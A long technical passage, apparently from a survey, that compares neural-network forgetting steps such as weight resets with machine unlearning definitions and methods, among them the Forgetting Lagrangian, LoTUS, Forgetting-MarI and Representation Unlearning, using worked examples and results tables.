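The outputs of the two new heads cancel out until training changes the first head, so adding them does not lower performance and is not a forgetting step. If adding them helps an agent as much as a reset does, then the reset helps because it provides fresh capacity, and the loss of information is a side effect.

### How much forgetting is best

Several of these experiments support the idea that an intermediate amount of forgetting works best. Ramkumar and colleagues varied the share of weights that LURE resets on CIFAR-10:

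| Share of weights reset | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 94.3% |
| 30% | 90.7% |
| 40% | 90.8% |

Their main results give 93.3% for what appears to be the same run at 20%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The peak is at 20% either way. Falzari and Sabatelli likewise found that an intermediate strength of noise worked best.

Zaidi and colleagues found evidence that complete forgetting discards too much information. At each stage, they replaced all the weights and passed on knowledge only by training the new network to imitate the old one's predictions. Without other safeguards, this method reached 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as ordinary training at 83.8%, while shrink and perturb reached 88.8%.

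The best share of weights to reset varies widely between methods. It was 20% for LURE, but LLF reset 75% of the network on the flower data, and the agents in the communication game had 90% of their weights reset. Comparing these methods on a common scale would require measuring how a reset affects what the network has learned.

The definition of forgetting by Sanati and colleagues leads to such a scale. Let q be a learner's predictions about future data, and let q* be the average, over many samples, of its new predictions after it trains on k examples drawn from q. Its propensity to forget is

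Γ = D(q‖q*)

where D is a divergence such as KL divergence. A positive value means a loss of predictive information.

For example, suppose a learner gives a coin a 2/3 chance of landing heads. An exact Bayesian learner would have Γ = 0. Now suppose that the learner instead stores a single weight w, predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w) and updates the weight after each toss by

w ← w + η(x − p)

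where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With a step size η of 1, a simulated toss moves p to 0.736 after heads or 0.507 after tails. The weighted average is 0.660, slightly below 2/3, and Γ is about 0.0001 nats. With η = 5, the average falls to 0.631 and Γ is about 25 times as large. The larger step forgets more, but it also lets the learner adapt faster if someone swaps the coin.

Sanati and colleagues compared forgetting with training efficiency by varying the size and momentum of small neural networks and measuring Γ with k = 40. Momentum carries part of each weight update over into the next. They found an advantage for intermediate forgetting, but it may have another cause, because size and momentum also affect training speed in other ways. Measuring Γ for LLF and LURE, with the reset counted as part of the update, would show whether resetting 20% and 75% of the weights causes similar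 amounts of forgetting.

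## Removing specific data: the retrained model as the standard

Forget-and-relearn is used to get a network that performs better after more training, while the goal of machine unlearning is to match the retrained model, which often still classifies many of the deleted examples correctly.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. Running a training procedure A on the retain set D_r therefore gives a distribution over models, not a single model. An unlearning algorithm R receives the original model A(D), the forget set D_f and often other data, and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set T of possible models,

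P( R(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ T ) = P( A(D_r) ∈ T )

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) notes that this equation can refer to either the models' weights or their outputs. The output version, which some researchers call weak unlearning, does not protect against an attacker who can inspect the weights.

Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model cannot show whether the distributions match. Two training runs on the same data can end with different weights, so the two models would usually differ even if the unlearning were exact. Estimating the distributions requires many retrained models, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining at all.

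Exact unlearning is easy if performance does not matter. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the example of a training procedure that returns the same model whatever the data. Leaving that model unchanged counts as exact unlearning, because retraining without the deleted data would produce the same model. The model an unlearning method produces therefore also has to perform well on the retain set.

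Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the distributions. In the most common version, two numbers ε and δ limit the difference in both directions:

P( A(D_r) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε P( R(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ T ) + δ

P( R(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε P( A(D_r) ∈ T ) + δ

If δ is zero and an attacker receives a model that is equally likely to come from unlearning or retraining, the attacker can guess which with a success rate of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and over 99% for ε = 5, so only small values of ε guarantee much protection. *A unified PAC-Bayesian framework for machine unlearning via information risk minimization* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) instead requires the KL divergence of the unlearned distribution from the retrained one to be at most ε.

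Some training procedures meet the approximate standard without any unlearning step. Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one example hardly changes the distribution over models, so the original model meets the standard after a single deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues caution that this guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1 for one example, the usual bound for 100 examples is 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Most differentially private models are also significantly less accurate, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

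### The Forgetting Lagrangian

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, by Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, defines unlearning by what an attacker could extract from the model. A scrubbing function S alters the weights w to remove information about the forget set. A readout function f is anything that the attacker computes from the altered weights, such as the model's error on a particular photograph. Scrubbing is perfect for a given f if

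D( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

The first distribution comes from training on all the data and then scrubbing. The second comes from training on only the retain set and then applying a reference operation S₀, which might add the same amount of noise as S. The reference operation must not use the forget set. Otherwise it could train a new model on all of D, and a scrubbing function that did nothing would pass the test.

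This condition covers only the information that the model adds. Anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face shows two eyes, and no change to the weights could prevent that.

If the divergence is above zero, it still limits what the attacker can learn. Let Y be any attribute of the forget set, and treat the forget set as random and the retain set as fixed. Then

I( Y; f(S(w)) ) ≤ average of D( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) )

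where the average is over possible forget sets. The proof has two steps. By the data-processing inequality, the readout cannot carry more information about Y than about the forget set as a whole. The information about the forget set is the average divergence of the readout's distribution, given each forget set, from its distribution across all forget sets. Replacing that overall distribution with any other fixed one can only increase the average divergence, and the retrained model supplies a fixed one because it does not depend on the forget set. Applying the bound to the weights themselves covers every possible readout function.

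Enough random noise would bring the divergence close to zero, but it would also ruin the model. The Forgetting Lagrangian is a single quantity that balances the two aims:

average loss on D_r after scrubbing + λ D( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) )

A larger λ puts more weight on removing information and less on keeping the model accurate.

For example, suppose that a model has one weight, which it sets to the mean of ten numbers. Nine of them have a mean of 1.0, and the tenth, which someone wants to delete, is 4.0. The original weight is 1.3 and the retrained weight is 1.0. If S and S₀ both add normal noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence is 0.3²/(2σ²) nats. If the loss is half the sum of the squared differences from the nine retained numbers, the noise adds 4.5σ² to it on average. The Lagrangian is then smallest when σ⁴ = 0.01λ:

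| λ | Standard deviation of the noise | Bound on extractable information (nats) | Loss added by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 4.5 |

### Scrubbing step by step

Noise is not the only way to reduce the divergence. The full method first moves the weights towards those of the retrained model and then adds noise to cover the remaining error:

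1. **Find the gradient.** When training has converged, the loss on the full dataset is at a minimum, so the gradients from the retain set and the forget set cancel out. In the example, the retain set's gradient at 1.3 is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and the deleted number's gradient is 1.3 − 4.0 = −2.7. The forget set is therefore enough to calculate both.
2. **Shift the weights.** Divide the retain set's gradient by the curvature B of its loss, which is 9 here, and subtract the result from the weight. This gives 1.3 − 2.7/9 = 1.0, the retrained weight. The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic and training has converged.
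3. **Add noise.** A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the shifted weights miss the retrained ones by some error. If this error has standard deviation σ_h in every direction, the noise that minimises the Lagrangian has standard deviation (λσ_h²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4).

The last formula adds little noise to weights that the retain set depends on heavily and more to the others. It also explains the table above, where the weight stayed at 1.3 and the gap of 0.3 replaced σ_h.

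Calculating the full curvature of a deep network takes too much computation, so the researchers replaced it with the Fisher information on the retain set and kept only one value per weight. This approximation was too crude for the second step, so their "Fisher forgetting" doesn't shift the weights and only adds noise to them. In practice, the researchers found that an exponent of −1/2 worked better than the −1/4 in the formula. This change makes the noise differ more between important and unimportant weights. A second variant, variational forgetting, searches directly for the most noise that can be added without raising the loss on the retain set too much. Falzari and Sabatelli later used the noise from Fisher forgetting in reinforcement learning.

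Without the shift, the method works only if the original and retrained weights are already close. To help keep them close, the researchers first trained each network on other images, then deleted only images used in a second stage of training. The guarantee therefore does not cover the first set of images.

### How many deleted examples a model should get wrong

The researchers tested these methods on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities. They deleted either 100 images from one class or the whole class. A small convolutional network then made the following errors on the deleted images:

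| Model | Lacuna-10, 100 images | CIFAR-10, 100 images | Lacuna-10, whole class | CIFAR-10, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained | 15.3% | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| More training on the retain set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| More training with random labels for the deleted images | 6.0% | 0% | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Class hidden in the output layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
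| Fisher forgetting | 8.0% | 23.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Variational forgetting | 8.0% | 6.3% | 100% | 100% |

Models retrained without 100 of the images still classified 84.7% and 80.7% of those images correctly. Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so both scores fall within the accuracy band if we apply it only to the deleted images. The model retrained without a whole class never labeled images of that class correctly, so its accuracy on them was 0%, which is below chance.

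The right error rate also depends on the network. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of ResNet18, the retrained models erred on 29.0% of the 100 Lacuna-10 images and 25.2% of the 100 CIFAR-10 images. The exact target for an unlearning method is therefore unknown without retraining. Yoon and colleagues accept a clearly stated substitute for the retrained model. New images of the same class are a natural choice, because the retrained model has not seen the deleted images either. Test images from all ten classes would be a worse guide. The retrained models erred on only 10.3% of those for Lacuna-10 and 14.6% for CIFAR-10, possibly because the class with the deletions was harder than average.

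The retrained model's errors depend on how the deleted examples affected the original model. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish an example's influence on its own prediction from its "cross-influence" on the predictions for other examples. If both are low, deletion should change almost nothing, and it may be correct to leave the original model alone. If only the first is high, the retrained model should fail on the deleted examples but not on others. If both are high, it should also get worse on other examples.

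Matching the retrained model's error does not prove that unlearning has succeeded. On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting came within about 4 percentage points of the retrained model's error on the 100 images, but it raised the error on the retain set from 0% to 8.0% and the error on test images from 14.4% to 19.8%. Its upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,400 nats, compared with 3,300 for the 100 Lacuna-10 images. Identifying which of 100 candidate images were in the training data takes at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, so both bounds are far too loose to rule out that all of them could be identified, though the true leakage could be much lower. On a simple two-dimensional classification problem, by contrast, the bound was below 1 nat.

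### Why overshooting exposes deleted data

Because deleted examples are supposed to look like new ones, a model that gets too many of them wrong gives them away. Suppose an attacker has 200 photographs of the same person, 100 of which the owner of the model has deleted and 100 of which were never in the training data. Suppose also that a model errs on 15% of photographs it has not seen. The attacker knows only whether the model classifies each photograph correctly:

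| Model | Errors on deleted photographs | Errors on never-used photographs | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 57.5% |
| Matches retraining | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 50% |
| Overshoots | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 92.5% |

With the original model, the attacker guesses that the correctly classified photographs were in the training data and the misclassified ones were not. The attacker is right about all 100 deleted photographs and 15 of the others. With the overshooting model, the attacker makes the opposite guesses and is right about all 100 deleted photographs and 85 of the others. In this example, lowering accuracy too far is worse for privacy than not unlearning at all.

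*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* reports a similar effect in the model's confidence. A retrained model is less confident about the deleted images than the original model is, but it still favours some classes over others. After training with random labels, the network's predictions for the deleted images were almost completely uncertain, unlike its predictions for any other images. The researchers call this a "Streisand effect", because trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

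The problem also arises when a model has to forget a whole task. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of forgetting that tries to make the model as wrong as possible on the removed data. Suppose a household robot learned to help with a medical treatment, and its owner later wants no trace of this left when a friend visits. If the robot's other skills would normally give it some ability at the task, complete incompetence would suggest that someone had deleted what it learned.

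### What retraining itself can reveal

Even a perfectly retrained model can expose deleted data to someone who has also seen the original model. In the example with ten numbers, anyone who knows both means and how many numbers there were can recover the deleted number, because 10 × 1.3 − 9 × 1.0 = 4.0.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion can also expose people who did not ask for their data to be deleted. Suppose a service publishes the median of five salaries: 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars. When the number of salaries is even, it uses the lower of the two middle values. If the highest earner withdraws, the published median changes from 40 to 30 thousand, which is someone else's salary.

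The median reveals one person's salary even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also construct cases in which a single published result can protect everyone. One uses a statistic that counts the distinct values whose number of copies leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker contributes a multiple of three copies of every possible value, and everyone else together contributes at most one copy of each. After the attacker withdraws two copies of a value, the statistic counts that value only if someone else's data also contain it. By withdrawing copies of different values and watching the statistic, the attacker can reconstruct the other people's data, even if the service adds a moderate amount of noise. A stronger version of the attack needs only a small number of deletions to reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

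Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard: a series of deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the initial model and the deleted values already reveal. Retraining remains the natural reference for a separate risk, which is that the forget set still influences the final model.

### Forgetting steps and unlearning compared

The two notions differ in what they apply to, what they compare the altered model with, what information must remain and what the operation may use:

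| | Forgetting step | Exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Data concerned | The whole training dataset | A chosen forget set |
| Reference point | The same network before the step | Models retrained on the retain set |
| Information afterwards | Some about the dataset | None about the forget set beyond what the retain set provides |
| Inputs | The network and random noise | The model, the forget set and often other data |

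If only the forget set is random, exact unlearning conflicts with condition (ii), because it leaves no information about that set and condition (ii) requires some information to remain. An operation can be both partial forgetting and exact unlearning only because partial forgetting may keep information about the retain set instead.

Retraining usually does satisfy both. Suppose the flower network classifies all 1,020 of its training images correctly and someone deletes 100 of them at random. A retrained network might classify the other 920 correctly and about 51 of the deleted ones, since its accuracy on new images is about 51%. Its accuracy on the original dataset would be about 95%, well inside the accuracy band, and it would still hold information about the 920. (The formal definition gives the operation no access to data, so this requires building the retain set into the operation itself.)

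When the forget set is small or typical, retraining may not count as partial forgetting. The retrained CIFAR-10 models classified about four in five of the deleted images correctly. After deleting only one such image, accuracy on the original dataset will often stay at 100%, which violates condition (i): the image's influence is gone, but the model has nothing to relearn. Deleting the entire dataset leaves a randomly initialised network, which violates condition (ii) because it holds no information about the data.

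Conversely, and more clearly, a forgetting step need not remove specific data. Later-layer forgetting (LLF) almost always acts as a forgetting step, but it does not remove the influence of any chosen example, because the early layers it keeps were trained on all the data. Immediately after the reset, the network also performs at about chance on the retain set, where a retrained model would normally do well.

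A forgetting step also fails as an exact unlearning algorithm for a more general reason. The operation that Zhou and colleagues define does not receive the forget set, so its output has the same distribution whichever examples someone wants to delete. For exact unlearning, that distribution would have to match the one produced by retraining without the first example, the one from retraining without the second, and so on, which is possible only if all these distributions are identical.

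### Unlearning from the model and the forget set alone

Adding the forget set to the inputs does not fully solve this problem. In the example with ten numbers, calculating the shift from 1.3 to 1.0 required the curvature of the retain set's loss, which is 9 because nine numbers remain. If the original dataset had contained four numbers with a mean of 1.3, deleting 4.0 would have left a mean of 0.4. The model and the forget set are the same in both cases, so they do not determine the retrained weight.

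Unlearning methods often use extra information about the training data. Jose and Simeone represent this information as a statistic of the dataset. They exclude the full dataset itself because the algorithm could then retrain from scratch without using the original model. Nguyen and colleagues describe stricter settings, including "zero-glance" unlearning, which can use part of the retain set but none of the deleted examples.

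Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study what unlearning can achieve with only the trained model and the forget set. They require the algorithm's result to be close to that of retraining for every dataset and every forget set up to a given size. They also require the algorithm to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, which excludes algorithms that always return the same output.

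One of their examples is a learner that looks for the boundary between negative and positive points on a line, and returns the leftmost positive point. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 5, 8 and 30, and another has them at 5, 20 and 30. Training returns 5 in both cases. If someone deletes the point at 5, retraining returns 8 for the first dataset and 20 for the second. The unlearning algorithm receives the same inputs both times, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which cannot be close to both answers. With 100 datasets that share a trained model but have different retrained models, the algorithm must give at least one of the correct answers a probability of 1% or less.

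The same problem affects standard methods such as the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For its strictest version, no useful forget-only algorithm can give a finite guarantee that holds for all datasets, even when it removes only one example.

Forget-only unlearning is possible if the model stores enough information to identify the result of retraining. Radić and colleagues calculate a minimum for this by listing possible deletion requests and adding up the new information in each retrained model:

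I(M; S) ≥ Σ H(Wᵢ | earlier W and all requests up to i) − allowance for error

Here M is the trained model, S is the dataset, and Wᵢ is the model that retraining would produce after request i. Conditioning on the earlier retrained models prevents double counting, because several requests may lead to the same result. The allowance is larger when the unlearning algorithm only has to match retraining approximately.

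Suppose the boundary learner's dataset has 1,000 points from a range of 16,000 possible positions. In the construction that Radić and colleagues use, the ordinary learner's output carries log₂(16,000/1,000) = 4 bits about the dataset. Supporting exact deletion of up to 100 points requires at least 100 times as much, or 400 bits, because each time the leftmost positive point is deleted, the next one becomes the boundary. The model must be able to supply each new boundary, but ordinary training keeps only the first.

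The gap can be even larger for ridge regression, which fits a linear model while keeping its coefficients small. Radić and colleagues construct datasets in which each example has a category and a label of +1 or −1. The labels in each category cancel out, so all the fitted coefficients are zero and carry no information about the dataset. After one example is deleted, however, the new coefficient for its category depends on how many examples remain in that category. For 800 examples, a model that can exactly delete any single example must store at least 158 bits.

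These results do not show that forget-only unlearning fails for every network or every request. A learner that stored an encoded copy of its whole dataset could support any deletion, and some requests hardly change the model. Large networks also memorise a great deal during ordinary training, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning algorithm could use that information. They have not calculated the minimum for modern architectures.

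Their lower bound implies that if a random reset leaves a network with less information than the minimum, no algorithm can guarantee to delete every possible forget set using only the reset network and the deleted examples. A network that has forgotten more about its data overall can therefore be harder to modify when someone asks to have specific data removed.

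## Separating the information to remove from the information to keep

If someone withdraws one photograph of a cat, a model retrained without it will still recognise cats, so an unlearning method that made the model worse at recognising cats in general would remove too much. The photograph itself might contribute only an unusual fur pattern that the model memorised. Several recent papers describe methods meant to separate general information from information specific to the withdrawn data, and to remove only the latter. Their definitions of unlearning are the closest to partial forgetting, because accuracy on the forget set is expected to fall while useful information is kept.

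### Global and subset-specific information

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, propose an unlearning method for image classifiers and derive a target for its accuracy. Let X be an image from the whole collection, which includes the forget set, the retain set and some images that the model has not trained on. Let X_s be an image from one subset, and f(X_s) the model's output for it. The argument has five steps:

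1. The information that the output carries about X_s has two parts: I(f(X_s); X_s) = I(f(X_s); X) + I(f(X_s); X_s | X). The first term on the right is "global information", such as the body shape that cats share. The second is "subset-specific information", such as one cat's fur pattern.
2. The original model has both kinds of information about the forget set, but a retrained model has only the global kind. Unlearning should therefore remove the subset-specific information and keep the rest.
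3. A model cannot have subset-specific information about images it has never seen. Its total information about unseen images can therefore stand in for the global information.
4. If the forget set and the unseen images have the same distribution, the unlearned model's output should leave as much uncertainty about a forget-set image as the original model's output leaves about an unseen one.
5. Lower uncertainty goes with higher accuracy, which is much easier to measure. The target is therefore

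accuracy of the unlearned model on the forget set = accuracy of the original model on unseen data

In an invented example, a classifier with ten balanced classes, and so a chance accuracy of 10%, correctly classifies 100% of the forget set and 85% of unseen images. The target for the forget set is therefore 85%, or about 850 of its 1,000 images. If unlearning lowered accuracy to chance, the model would get only 100 right and lose 750 correct answers that it could have given without ever seeing those images. If the forget set is a tenth of the training data and accuracy on the rest stays at 100%, reaching the target lowers overall training accuracy to 98.5%, which meets the requirement that a forgetting step reduce it.

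The target is meant for cases where the retain set still contains other images of the same classes. To delete a whole class, Spartalis and colleagues set the target to zero.

### How LoTUS lowers accuracy

LoTUS starts with two copies of the original model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, and the other, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. For images in the retain set, the teacher's probabilities are sharpened towards a single class. For images in the forget set, LoTUS adds random noise to the teacher's scores and divides them by a temperature τ, which makes the probabilities more even when τ is above 1. The temperature depends on the distance from the target:

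τ = exp( α × [student's accuracy on the forget set − teacher's accuracy on unseen data] )

Spartalis and colleagues use α = 2. In the invented example, τ starts at exp(2 × 0.15), or about 1.35. It falls to 1.11 when the student's accuracy reaches 90%. If accuracy drops to 80%, below the target, τ becomes 0.90 and the probabilities become sharper again.

The researchers deleted about a tenth of the training images from each of four datasets and compared LoTUS with eight other methods, using a vision transformer and a ResNet18. They averaged each method's gap from a retrained model over four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test images, and the success rate of a membership inference attack. LoTUS had the smallest gap, or tied for it, in seven of the eight tests, although it used only 30% of the retain set. For the transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, LoTUS took 13 minutes,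 while retraining took 229. On CIFAR-10, using AI-generated images as the unseen data worked about as well as using real ones.

LoTUS often missed its own target, however:

| Network and dataset | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test images | LoTUS, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| Transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 90% | 90% | 96% |
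| Transformer, MUFAC (faces) | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 57% | 60% | 81% |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 59% | 91% |
| ResNet18, MUFAC (faces) | 47% | 56% | 86% |

(The 59% follows from the gaps that Spartalis and colleagues report between the retrained model and the other methods.)

Spartalis and colleagues argue that the high accuracy on the forget set shows preserved usefulness, not poor unlearning. They cite the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. By this measure, LoTUS's predictions on the forget set were the closest of nine methods to the retrained model's, or tied for closest, in every test, but they could still differ substantially. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet18 still classified 91% of the deleted images correctly after LoTUS, compared with 58% for a model that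 had never seen them. Most of that difference is probably the memorisation that LoTUS is meant to remove.

The type of noise may be part of the reason. LoTUS uses Gumbel noise, and with this noise the chance that a class gets the highest noisy score equals the teacher's probability for that class, whatever the temperature. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to one class for a memorised image, the student's target will therefore have a different top class only 1% of the time.

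### Testing the derivation

The split in step 1 is a correct identity, but its second, subset-specific term does not measure memorisation. Spartalis and colleagues obtain X_s by filtering X. If the filter is a fixed function, X determines X_s, so the output adds no information about X_s once X is known. The second term is then zero for every model, including one that has memorised the whole forget set. If X_s is an image picked at random from the collection, the term measures how much information the output carries about which image was picked. Step 2 requires the term to be zero for a retrained model, but it would not be, because a retrained model also gives different outputs for a cat and a dog.

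Steps 3 and 4 have a related problem. A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. The mutual information between input and output is then the entropy of the output, which does not depend on whether the answers are right. If the output is one of ten classes and the model chooses each equally often, the mutual information is 3.3 bits at any accuracy. If the output is a full list of probabilities that differs for every image, it identifies the image exactly. No uncertainty about the image remains for the original, retrained or unlearned model, so the equality in step 4 holds before any unlearning.

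Step 5 relies on Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error for a given amount of uncertainty. Here, the inequality bounds the error of guessing the image from the output, but the target concerns the error of guessing the label. Suppose a forget set has 5,000 images in ten balanced classes and a model classifies every image correctly. Each predicted class still leaves 500 possible images, so a guess at the image would be right 0.2% of the time, even though classification accuracy is 100%.

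Even if the step were restated in terms of labels, accuracy and uncertainty would not be interchangeable. Suppose two classifiers each have ten balanced classes and 85% accuracy. When the first is wrong, it always confuses a given class with the same neighbour, so its answer leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the true label. The second spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes, so its answer leaves 1.09 bits.

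A sound version of the split would use the weights W and treat the datasets as random, as in the definition of a forgetting step. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(W; D_r, D_f) = I(W; D_r) + I(W; D_f | D_r)

The last term is the information about the forget set that the retain set does not provide. It is zero for a retrained model, whose weights depend only on the retain set and random numbers. This matches the idea behind LoTUS. However, nobody can calculate these quantities for a large network, and they do not give an accuracy target.

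### A simpler case for the accuracy target

The target can be justified without information theory. A model retrained without the forget set has seen neither that set nor the unseen images, so its expected accuracy is the same on both if they are random samples from the same source. The original model's accuracy on unseen images is a good estimate of this expected accuracy, as long as the forget set is small enough that removing it from training would barely affect performance on new images.

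The retrained models in the table support this argument. On the six random splits, their accuracy on the forget set was within 3 percentage points of their accuracy on test images. On MUFAC, which has a fixed forget set with a different mix of classes, the difference was 8 or 9 points. The target is therefore a reasonable check for random deletions but a poor one for unusual images, which are often the ones a model has memorised. Reaching the target, like any match in error rates, does not prove that unlearning has succeeded.

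### Marginal information

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for language models in *Forgetting-MarI*. In their example, a developer has permission to use a *Washington Post* article but not a *New York Times* article about the same event. Removing all the information in the *Times* article would also erase the facts of the event. Removing its "marginal information" would erase only what it adds to the *Post* article, such as its phrasing and any details the *Post* article lacks.

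To measure this, they average the model's next-token probabilities over the retain set, which gives a distribution pʳ, and over the forget set, which gives pᵘ. The average for the combined data is

pᵈ = αpʳ + (1 − α)pᵘ

where α is the retain set's share. The marginal information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between pᵈ and pʳ, averaged over positions in the text. It is zero when adding the forget set does not change the average predictions. Forgetting-MarI trains the model to reduce this quantity while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

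The quantity also limits how well an observer can detect the difference. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a token comes from pᵈ or pʳ, and the observer has to guess which. The best possible success rate satisfies

success rate ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(1 − I)

where I is the marginal information in bits, h is the entropy of a biased coin, and h⁻¹ returns the probability between 0 and ½ that has the given entropy. At I = 0 the observer can only guess, and at I = 0.01 the bound is about 56%.

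A small marginal information value is weak evidence when the forget set is small. Suppose the forget set is a tenth of the data, and the model's predictions for it use completely different words from its predictions for the retain set, so an observer could tell the two sets apart perfectly. But pᵈ is nine-tenths the same as pʳ, so the marginal information is 0.05 bits and the bound is 63%. Xu and colleagues also bound how far the model's confidence in a forgotten text can stand out. That bound accounts for the forget set's size by dividing by its share of the data, which makes the bound ten times looser here.

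In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a Harry Potter novel, then deleted the sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron one character at a time. The table shows how often the final models predicted the next token correctly, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Method | Retained sentences | Sentences about the three characters | Another book in the series | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
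| Raise the loss on the forget set, stay close to the original on the retain set | 49.3% | 7–15% | 28.9% | 34 billion |
| Raise the loss on the forget set, lower it on the retain set | 78.2% | 11–16% | 31.7% | 61,550 |
| Preference training | 79.9% | 42–50% | 33.4% | 40.3 |
| Forgetting-MarI | 60.4% | 13–15% | 34.9% | 38.5 |

Forgetting-MarI was the only method that forgot all three characters and could still model ordinary text, but it may have forgotten too much. The model predicted 35% of tokens in a book outside its fine-tuning data, so by the reasoning behind LoTUS's target, its accuracy on the deleted sentences should have been closer to 35% than to 15%. This comparison is rough because sentences about one character may be harder to predict than average. When the researchers deleted a tenth of the book's sentences at once, the resulting model closely matched one fine-tuned without them.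 Both models had probably already been trained on the novel before fine-tuning, so this test covers only the influence of fine-tuning.

### Marginal information without a retrained model

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, develop the wider framework. They object that nobody can check a claim to have matched a retrained model without building one. Their alternative standard needs only the released model and the original data: the marginal information must be below a chosen limit, and the loss on the retain set must be close to the lowest possible. In training, they minimise

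(1 − λ) × loss on the retain set + λ × marginal information

The method was tested on MNIST by deleting 99.5% of the images of the digit 3. Marginal information rose and fell almost exactly with accuracy on the deleted images, and the method's results stayed closer to those of a retrained model than the results of two competing methods did.

This was a favourable case, because the original model predicted "3" for nearly every image in the forget set and for very few in the retain set. If the forget set is a random tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset, a classifier that has memorised every image gives each class an average probability of about 10% on both sets. Averaging the outputs removes information about individual examples, so the marginal information is close to zero before any unlearning, even if a membership inference attack could pick out the training images.

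A retrained model can also fail the test. A model retrained without any 3s may label most 3s as 5s or 8s, so its average output on them would be quite different from its average output on the retain set. Xu and Strohmer's theorem reflects this by bounding the distance between the output distributions of the unlearned and retrained models by the sum of three terms. One depends on how well both models perform on the retain set, and another depends on the marginal information. The third is the difference between the retrained model's outputs on the retain set and on the combined data, which no unlearning method can reduce. Low marginal information therefore implies that the unlearned model is similar to a retrained one only when the retrained model's outputs on those two sets are similar.

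### Compressing the features

Other methods remove information from a network's internal features. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained to minimise βI(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), so that its features Z carry little information about the input X but enough about the label Y. To delete examples, CRFU further reduces the information that the features carry about them, while a "remembering constraint" limits the damage to earlier knowledge. This is meant to stop attackers from reconstructing deleted data by comparing the model's outputs before and after deletion. On MNIST, CRFU improved the defence against such attacks by about 200% and reduced accuracy by 1.5%.

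Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the trained network as it is and insert a small transformation before its output layer. It turns the features Z into new features Z′, which should meet two conditions:

- Keep: I(Z′; Z | X_r) = 0, where X_r is an input from the retain set.
- Forget: I(Z′; X_f) = 0, where X_f is an input from the forget set.

The first condition is ineffective, for much the same reason as LoTUS's subset-specific term. The network computes Z from the input without any randomness, so knowing X_r leaves no uncertainty about Z. The condition therefore holds for every transformation, including one that replaces all features with zeros. In practice, the training loss protects the retain set by penalising the squared distance between old and new features for retained images.

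A second loss term penalises the squared distance between the new features of each forgotten image and the features of images from the whole dataset. By itself, this term would move every forgotten image to the average of all features. Its weight is only β = 0.001, so preserving the retain set takes priority.

The approach works well for whole classes. Almudévar and Ortega deleted one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet, with these accuracies on test images:

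| Dataset | Retained classes, retrained model | Retained classes, Representation Unlearning | Deleted classes, retrained model | Deleted classes, Representation Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.7% | 58.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the method was 233 times faster than retraining. A variant that does not need the retain set was 757 times faster, but its accuracy on the retained classes was only 51.6%.

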